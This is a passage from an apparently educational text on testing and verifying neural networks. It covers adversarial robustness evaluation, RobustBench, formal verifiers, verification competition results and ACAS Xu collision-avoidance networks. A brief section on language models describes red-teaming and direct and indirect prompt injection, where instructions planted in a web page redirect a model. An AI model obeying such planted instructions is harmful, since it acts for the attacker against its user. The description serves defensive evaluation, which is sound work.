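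Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences from papers at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on useless gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, using only changes that the original papers permitted.

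Some of these defences cleaned up the image with an operation that had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, much as the tester does with the rounding above. Other defences altered each image at random, which made any single gradient misleading, so the attack averaged gradients over many random alterations. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't depend on useless gradients, and the claims made for it held up.

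Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack isn't working properly. A single-step attack should never beat a many-step one, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Random sampling should not find failures that a gradient search misses, but it does in the braking network when the gradient search starts at d = 0.1 and v = 0.6. These checks take little effort, and any report of high robust accuracy should include them.

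An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues used such attacks to break 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The paper behind one of these defences claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits even if an attacker changed 55 pixels. This was implausible, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The developers had tested the defence only on adversarial examples made for the undefended model.

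Despite better guidelines, weak attacks still make some defences look stronger than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a later defence, and warns that adaptive tests can also contain bugs. The same problem has also affected defences against the theft of private training data. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple adaptations of the attack recovered substantially more private information against most of the defences tested.

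### Standardised robustness results

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, which makes results easier to compare and careless tuning less likely. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, two are versions of PGD, one looks for the nearest point where the model's decision changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients.

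The choice of attack still affects results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for 17 models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 11 models that scored lowest against 100 steps of PGD all scored 2.3 to 6 points lower against AutoAttack. The stronger attack also changed the order of some models. One model beat another by 48.4% to 46.0% against PGD but lost to it by 42.4% to 43.1% against AutoAttack.

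RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 robust models with ordinary ones. These are the leading results under ℓ∞ bounds:

| Data set | Bound | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
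| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for the same bound in 2017. But a change too small for most people to notice still makes the best model misclassify about a quarter of the images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect the latest methods.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it comes to the worst possible attack, so high robust accuracy may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. The usual practice of testing at a single bound also hides how much a model's ranking depends on that bound. When they varied the bound, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They recommend measuring accuracy over the whole range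 of bounds, which would let buyers look up the accuracy for the size of change that worries them.

### Do small pixel changes matter?

One argument for testing small changes is that they don't change the correct answer. If nobody can see the difference between two pictures, the label for the first also applies to the second, and the tester needs no new oracle. After a large change, the original label may no longer apply. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier claim of 70% accuracy under pixel changes of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could achieve that accuracy.

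Small changes are also a real threat when an attacker can submit digital files directly. The attacker can find them with black-box attacks, without access to the model's weights, and a person checking the image may not notice them.

But many real attackers use simpler means. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures of someone else. In a later case, according to prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

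One study examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating pixel changes. These simple edits can get a phishing page at least as far as human review, and a test restricted to tiny pixel changes would not cover them. The sample can't rule out that some attackers do calculate pixel changes, because it excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted.

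One argument for testing small changes even if no attacker makes them is that they expose fragile features. Vassilev and colleagues say one possible explanation for adversarial examples is that image models rely on patterns that don't match human perception. A model that recognises a cow by a faint texture could fail when the farm buys a new camera. This is plausible, but a low score under attack doesn't show how often the model will fail with the new camera. Only tests with that camera's pictures can measure that. Robustness is also only loosely linked to human-like perception. The defence tested in 2024 had gradients that looked meaningful to people but had very little robustness.

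A robustness figure for small pixel changes measures security only where attackers can make such changes and have no easier way to attack the system. For other systems, a low figure is a warning sign to investigate.

### Who gains from an error

Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud checks are built to stop attackers, who make money when these systems fail. The attackers adapt when they are blocked. If a filter blocks 99.9% of last month's spam, for example, the senders will change their messages, and the filter may soon block a smaller share.

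For such systems, the permitted changes are those that keep the attack working, rather than those within a pixel bound. An altered malware file must still run and do its damage, and an altered phishing page must still convince its victim. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods from image attacks often produce inputs that could not exist in practice. The tester has to list the permitted changes, and it makes sense to start with the easy ones that criminals already use. In a more elaborate attack, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training a substitute for it and studying what the substitute let through, though Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration rather than an attack by criminals.

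By contrast, hardly anyone has a reason to attack a model that predicts how many loaves a bakery will sell. Its owner learns more from checking forecasts for holidays and heatwaves than from searching for the worst possible combination of inputs. But incentives can change, as when farmers' subsidies start to depend on a model that estimates crop health from satellite images. The braking network has an attacker only if somebody can interfere with its sensors, for instance by physically attacking its cameras and lidar.

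### Language models

Text has no simple equivalent of a pixel bound, because one extra word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Testers of language models therefore rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people or other models act as attackers and try to make the system break its rules.

Prompt injection is an attempt to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The NIST taxonomy separates direct attacks, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect ones, where the attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. In an indirect attack, the user may be the victim. A successful attack can do more damage when the model can search company files or run commands, because the attacker can then make the model take actions as well as produce text.

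A useful threat model for such a system specifies whose text the model reads, which data and tools it can reach, and what counts as a breach. Some breaches are easy to detect automatically. For example, a script can check whether the system sent a planted secret to an outside address. But a person or another model usually has to judge whether an answer gives dangerous help, which brings back the oracle problem.

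An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A red-team report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how long they worked and what they knew about the defences. Blocking the specific prompts the testers found may leave the underlying weakness in place. Vassilev and colleagues caution that most defences for AI systems are based on experience rather than proof and may fail against new attacks.

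### When adversarial testing pays for itself

Adversarial testing takes a moderate amount of computation for models of ordinary size. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack used up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image under ℓ2 bounds. At that rate, testing 1,000 images takes about 7.6 million passes. For a model with an unusual defence, paying a specialist to design an adaptive attack is probably the larger expense.

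The developer also has to be able to act on the result, and the best-tested remedy for small perturbations lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models averaged 73.12% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack. Ordinary models of the same basic design scored 8.52 points higher on unaltered images. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally harmful. Switching to a robust model then reduces the total harm only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

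Adversarial testing is therefore well suited to fraud checks, malware detectors and language models with access to private data, where attackers exist and one successful attack can do serious harm. It also suits developers who want to search quickly for faults before trying a slower method. The braking network's fault takes 14 short searches to find. After the repair changes the weight from 4 to 3, every search in the region would find nothing, but only a proof over the whole perturbation set could establish that no fault remains there.

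## Formal verification of neural networks

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region at once. The statement has the form

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

where X is the region of inputs, f is the network and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the braking network, X contains every reading with *d* from 0 to 0.2 and *v* from 0.5 to 1, and Y contains every score above 0.

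A verifier may prove a property, find an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stop without an answer, usually because time has run out. A sound verifier never reports that a false property is proven. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a violation. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be useful, because its proofs are valid even if it often stops without an answer.

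### One data point or a whole operating region

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness, the requirement that the answer stay the same for every input near a given one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, define it for an input x₀ and a distance δ:

for every x, ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

If a robustness check compares a network's outputs on nearby images with f(x₀), its output on the original image, a network that misclassifies a stop sign passes as long as it gives all the nearby images the same wrong label. Testers therefore normally use the correct label in place of f(x₀).

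Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proven local robustness. Like ordinary accuracy, it is measured on a sample, so it is an estimate of the same share among new images.

The braking specification covers a whole operating region, so it needs no test images. Such specifications are practical when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of control tasks with two to six state variables, where the verifier has to prove a safety condition for every state within fixed limits. The best tools proved the condition in six of the 12 cases and found violations in the other six.

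The region a proof covers also has to matter in practice. Xu and colleagues considered changes to the features that a network's earlier layers had computed from a picture of a handwritten 6. They showed that the network kept its label under changes of up to 0.2, while a change of 0.3 could turn the answer into a 5. Because the proof covers changes to these features, it doesn't establish how far the picture's pixels can safely change.

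All these are open-loop properties, meaning they concern one run of the network, from input to output. A proof that the controller brakes doesn't establish that the vehicle stops in time. Stopping in time is a closed-loop property, meaning it concerns the whole system over time, as the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

### Bounds on the output

The simplest verifiers use interval bounds. They work out the smallest and largest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time. For the braking network:

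1. The difference v − d lies between 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 1 − 0 = 1, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 1.
2. The sum d + v − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score y = h1 − 4·h2 − 0.1 is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.6 and at most 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9.

This result is inconclusive, since the score could be on either side of 0. The lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest h1, which needs a speed of 0.5, with the largest h2, which needs a speed of 1. In a deep network, the bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

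Linear bound propagation is more precise because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. In this region h1 always equals v − d, but the graph of h2 against d + v has a bend at 1. A straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies on or above it everywhere:

h2 ≤ (2/7)(d + v − 0.5)

Putting this into the score gives

y ≥ (v − d) − (8/7)(d + v − 0.5) − 0.1 = 33/70 − (15/7)d − (1/7)v

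The right-hand side is smallest at d = 0.2 and v = 1, which raises the lower bound from −0.6 to −0.1. That reading is also a possible violation to test. Running the network on it gives exactly −0.1, so the violation is real. In larger networks, the input that minimizes the bound often does not violate the property.

Now take the repaired network, with weight 3 in place of 4. Interval bounds give y ≥ 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.4, which again decides nothing. Linear bounds give

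y ≥ 23/70 − (13/7)d + (1/7)v

which is smallest at d = 0.2 and v = 0.5, where it is about 0.029. This is above 0, so the repaired network brakes at every reading in the region. The true minimum is 0.1, but a loose bound is enough for a proof if it falls on the right side of the limit.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the developer requires a score of at least 0.05 as a safety margin. The repaired network meets this requirement, but a lower bound of 0.029 can't prove it. The verifier can then consider two cases, one where h2 is inactive and equals 0, and one where it is active and equals d + v − 1. In each case the score is a linear function of the readings.

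| Case | Score with weight 4 | Lowest value | Score with weight 3 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2 inactive (d + v ≤ 1) | v − d − 0.1 | 0.2 | v − d − 0.1 | 0.2 |
| h2 active (d + v ≥ 1) | 3.9 − 5d − 3v | −0.1 | 2.9 − 4d − 2v | 0.1 |

With weight 3, the score is at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves the stricter requirement. With weight 4, the inactive case is safe, but the violation occurs in the active case, at d = 0.2 and v = 1.

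Branch and bound repeats this reasoning for larger networks:

1. The verifier calculates a lower bound for the whole region and stops with a proof if the bound is high enough.
2. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, for example with PGD, and stops if it finds one.
3. If the search fails, it picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive and splits the problem into those two cases.
4. It treats each case in the same way, with tighter bounds because it now knows the state of one more neuron.

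The proof is complete when the verifier has dealt with every case. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the annual verification competition combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, also tightens its bounds by automatically adjusting the bounding lines.

A verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. For the repaired braking network, it can halve the range of speeds and then halve the uppermost piece twice. This leaves four ranges: 0.5 to 0.75, 0.75 to 0.875, 0.875 to 0.9375 and 0.9375 to 1. Plain interval bounds then prove that the score is above 0 in each range. This works well with two inputs, but halving the range of every input produces 2^n pieces for *n* inputs, which is far too many for an image.

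### Where the exponential cost comes from

Splitting on neurons can also produce too many cases to check. Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with *n* undecided neurons may need 2^n of them, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

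Verifying a neural network can be hard because even a small network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause in the puzzle joins three true-or-false variables, as in "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every such puzzle.

The network that encodes the puzzle represents true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron max(0, x3 − x1 − x2) is 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true, so adding up one such neuron per clause counts the false clauses. A second output rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For each input x, it includes the term x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Both outputs can be 0 at the same time exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT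 puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

The worst case does not always occur in practice. The verifier does not need to split a neuron, like h1 in the braking network, that is always active or always inactive in the region, and a good bound can settle a case long before the verifier has split every neuron. The difficulty of verification therefore depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the size of the network. The competition uses ReluSplitter, a program that makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more undecided neurons.

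Developers can design networks to be easier to verify. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) recommend small networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than those with a few wide layers. They also suggest replacing one large network with several small ones, each handling part of the input range.

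### What verifiers achieved in the competitions

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools on a regular track of 16 benchmarks. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 instances, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in 1,082.

The 2026 competition had 13 ranked tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

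| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance controllers | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predictors of aircraft-part wear | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
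| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and when only a few pixels can change, most neurons are likely to keep their state. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound. The benchmark's designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification tractable. The resulting models classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow pixel changes of just 1/255.

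The 93.8% figure is a poor guide to how a verifier will perform on other networks. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the instances, and without them the figure falls to 90.9%. Participants vote on which benchmarks count, and some designers remove instances that are too easy to prove or to attack. The results also depend on the time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

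SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% of the winner's number, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's number. Simple methods were therefore enough to find most of the violations in this collection, but most of the proofs needed stronger methods.

The remaining violations can matter. One benchmark checks whether networks that plan power grid operation respect physical limits such as line capacity. Its designers chose the settings so that a simple PGD attack would find nothing. The winner still found violations in six of the 69 instances and proved 62 properties. Better attacks, as well as case splitting, may have helped find the six, but a developer who relied on the simple attack would have missed them all.

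For image classifiers, making proofs possible still greatly reduces accuracy. One benchmark uses networks that their developer trained specifically to be provable. At a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better of the two has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. The leading model in Bunzel's comparison scores far higher, at 75.3% and 93.6% respectively, although its 75.3% is based on failed attacks rather than proofs.

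Even for these networks, the verifier can't decide every property within a practical time limit. The developer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. If each of those ran to the limit, they took about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. The timeouts also make it unclear which network is better. At a bound of 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% with 6.6% of properties undecided, so its true figure could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3% with 14.3% undecided, so its true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and it may be the more robust of the two.

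### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. The winner gave one and the newcomer Agate gave 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much more dangerous because it gives no input to check.

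The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This check is weak on the vision transformer benchmark because its designers removed the instances for which they could find adversarial examples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances in the benchmark, while the winner reported 123. The 77 extra proofs could be a real advance, but they need an independent check because ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

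Rounding causes subtler problems. Many verifiers model networks as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network whose score is very close to the limit can violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

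Kaulen and colleagues found such counterexamples in 2025 and scored the regular track in two ways. They marked 62 answers as wrong when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when it could miss by up to a millionth, because more counterexamples then contradicted other tools' proofs. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. It is a falsifier that samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, but it may declare a property proven if it finds no violation. This is not a proof, and its developer openly describes these results as unsound.

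Under the stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible but, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, don't show what the network would do on other hardware.

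A developer can reduce the risk by proving a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. The repaired braking network has a minimum score of 0.1, so an error in the sixth decimal place makes no difference. The proof should also cover the version of the network that the product will run, since compressing a network for a cheaper chip changes its weights.

### Checking the verifier

One way to check a verifier is to give it problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into networks. In 2026, several tools got all 100 right, but SuperSimple got 14 wrong. SoundnessBench contains violations designed to evade attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 but also gave one wrong answer, its only one in the regular track. These networks are artificial, so the results don't show how often real networks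 contain faults that are this hard to find.

A tester can also compare the verifier's bounds with actual runs. If a verifier reports that the original braking network always scores above 0, a single run at d = 0.2 and v = 1 disproves it. ACT automates this kind of check. A second verifier also helps if it doesn't share code with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same library to compute their bounds, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

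A proof certificate would be better still, because it records the steps of the proof so that a much simpler program can check them. For the repaired braking network, the certificate would show that the score is at least 0.2 when h2 is inactive and at least 0.1 when it is active, and the checker would confirm both bounds and that no other case exists. The user then has to trust only the checker. A certificate for a large network may have to record very many cases. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, though the organisers call this a long-term goal.

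### Probabilistic guarantees

When a network is too large for a proof, some tools offer a probabilistic guarantee instead. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, can do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws conclusions from a sample of runs.

In the simplest version of the method, a tester runs the braking network on 99 random readings and notes the lowest score. If a new reading comes from the same distribution, each of the 100 readings is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new reading scores below all the others is at most 1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so the method can handle much larger networks.

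But the original braking network has about a 72% chance of braking at all 99 readings, and the tester would then have a valid 99% guarantee for a faulty network. As with the rule of three, the guarantee holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, so it gives no protection against an attacker.

### Text classifiers

Researchers have so far applied formal verification to small language classifiers rather than whole language models. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses two data sets. One contains questions about whether the user is talking to a person or a machine, which chatbots may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries that a chatbot could answer with harmful advice.

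A language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons then classifies it. To define a region, the designers altered letters and words in a sentence, had a language model paraphrase it, and drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

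The two best tools settled all 1,080 instances in 2026. They proved 418 properties (39%) and found violations of the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifier to resist attacks within such boxes.

Neither result transfers directly to sentences. A point in the box may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write, so some of the 662 violations may be harmless. And a new paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the model that produces the embeddings, which is far larger than the classifier. Still, a proven classifier could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, as the designers suggest, if its developers test separately how well the boxes capture real paraphrases.

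### When a proof is worth the work

Formal verification first requires a specification worth proving. Good specifications usually come from physics or engineering rather than from a data set. For networks that predict wear in aircraft parts, Collins Aerospace specified that the predicted remaining life must lie in an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges, and must move in the right direction when certain readings change. An engineer can judge whether these requirements are right. Even a perfect set of local robustness proofs would not cover most of what a pedestrian detector has to do.

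Metamorphic relations can also serve as specifications. The latest version of the competition's specification language can describe several runs of the same network. A verifier can therefore try to prove over all pairs of readings that a higher speed does not turn the brakes off, whereas a metamorphic tester would check a sample of pairs.

The network must also be tractable to verify, which a team can test early by running a free verifier on a prototype for a few hours. If the verifier times out on most properties, the team can still choose a smaller network or a narrower region, which is much harder once the design is final.

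Finally, the model must rarely change, because a proof applies to only one set of weights. In the braking network, changing a single weight from 4 to 3 reversed the result. Weeks of computing time can be worthwhile for a controller that stays in service for ten years. A fraud model retrained every Monday would need new proofs each week, and a slow verifier would finish only after the model had been replaced.

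## Collision-avoidance networks, where verification is affordable

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must carry. Every second, ACAS Xu reads the position and speed of its own aircraft and of a nearby one, called the intruder, and advises whether to turn. Its early neural networks became one of the most popular benchmarks in verification research, so several methods have results on the same small system.

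The designers first computed the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which was too large for aircraft computers. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). To save memory, engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, which together need less than 3 MB.

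Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them determine which of the 45 networks runs. These two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values, and the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other five quantities are the inputs to each network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft.

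Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50, of the same kind as those in the braking network.

### What 1.5 million simulations could not show

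Engineers assessed the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 10,000 when sensors and controls were slightly inaccurate. Engineers can use this estimate to compare the risk with and without the system, but not to determine whether the networks or the inaccuracies caused the near collisions.

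The simulations also leave large gaps between the tested inputs. If each encounter required 100 decisions, the networks would have run 150 million times, or about 3.3 million times each. Spread evenly over five inputs, those 3.3 million runs would cover only about 20 values per input. The distance to the intruder can be up to 60,760 feet, so neighbouring values would be about 3,000 feet apart, although a near collision means coming within 500 feet. A tester can check every entry in a lookup table, but a network also produces outputs for all the values in between. Katz and colleagues concluded that simulations could not rule out faults between tested inputs, and developed Reluplex to search for them.

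### How Reluplex delays case splits

Reluplex avoids most of the case splits that can make verification slow. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities.

1. Reluplex looks for an input in the region whose output violates the property.
2. It treats the value entering each neuron and the value leaving it as separate variables, and at first ignores the rule that connects them.
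3. The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
4. If the two values for a neuron break the rule that the output is max(0, input), Reluplex changes one of them to fit the other. It then repairs any linear constraints that this change has broken.
5. If the same neuron needs repair five times, Reluplex splits it into the active and inactive cases.

The search ends with a counterexample if all the constraints hold at once, or with a proof if every case leads to a contradiction.

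A simplified search on the original braking network shows how this can work without any splits. Reluplex looks for a reading in the region with a score of 0 or less. At d = 0.1 and v = 0.6, h1 is 0.5, so an h2 of 0.1 would bring the score down to 0. But d + v − 1 is −0.3 there, so h2 should be 0. To fix this, the search raises v to 1, which makes d + v − 1 equal to 0.1. Now h1 is 0.9 and the score is 0.4, so h2 has to rise to 0.2, which requires d = 0.2. At that reading, h1 is 0.8 and the score is −0.1. All the constraints now hold, so the search has found the fault.

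Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each neuron as it goes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about the aircraft networks in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three within four hours.

### Ten properties, one of them wrong

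Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that describe sensible advice in particular situations. These are some of their results:

| Property | Requirement | Networks proven | Networks violating it | Timeouts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 394,517 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 82,882 |
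| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 28,156 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | not given |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40,102 |

Property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing, or about 2.7 hours for each network proven. All ten properties took about ten days, not counting the timeouts. Katz and colleagues didn't claim a strict guarantee, because Reluplex rounds its calculations. To limit the error, they measured how much had accumulated every 5,000 steps and restored the original equations when it grew too large.

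The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the lookup table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

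A verifier can show that a network violates its specification, but an engineer has to decide which one is wrong. Testing the specification first can save time. Here, the developers could have checked property 2 against the lookup table before spending almost a day on verification. If the table had violated the property too, they would have known to reconsider the property. A wrong specification is more dangerous when the network satisfies it, because a successful proof gives engineers no reason to recheck the specification.

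The verification competition still tests property 2 on all 45 networks, so that property probably accounts for about 35 of the 47 violations that verifiers found on this benchmark in 2026. The competition also tests property 3 on three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. These networks cover encounters where no turn is in progress and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, report that all three violate the property. But "clear of conflict" may be good advice when the aircraft have a minute or more to spare. The benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers, but its violation count is a poor measure of the networks' faults.

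### From days to minutes

Verifying these properties is now much faster. The competition allows 116 seconds for each combination of network and property, a limit Kaulen and colleagues chose so that all 186 combinations would fit within six hours. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner settled all of them, including property 7, which Reluplex never settled and which took another verifier 1.7 hours in 2020. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the winner ran on a graphics processor.

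The size of the input region can matter as much as the speed of the verifier. Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to prove local robustness around one input to an aircraft network. The proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01 on the network's internal scale, but over four hours when it could change by 0.1.

Xiang and Shao reduced the work by verifying a smaller network in place of the original. They trained networks with 20 neurons to imitate the originals and calculated the largest possible difference between the two outputs. If the small network satisfies property 3 by more than this difference, the original must satisfy it too. This settled 18 of 27 networks. Each check took less than 1.2 seconds, while checking the same originals directly took up to 94 seconds. For the other nine, the difference was too large to draw a conclusion.

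### Running every case

With so few input variables, a developer can check the network without a verifier. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents a method that rounds every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid before the network runs. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a tester can run them all, as with the 1,071 rounded readings of the braking network.

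Their grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four values for each speed:

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

Jia and Rinard couldn't get the original training data, so they trained two networks on a similar open-source system. Enumerating all the cases on one processor core took 0.384 seconds for the small network, which has 250 neurons, and 0.866 seconds for the large one, which has 700. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check a single property on the large network but 0.622 seconds on the small one, so the advantage of enumeration depends heavily on network size.

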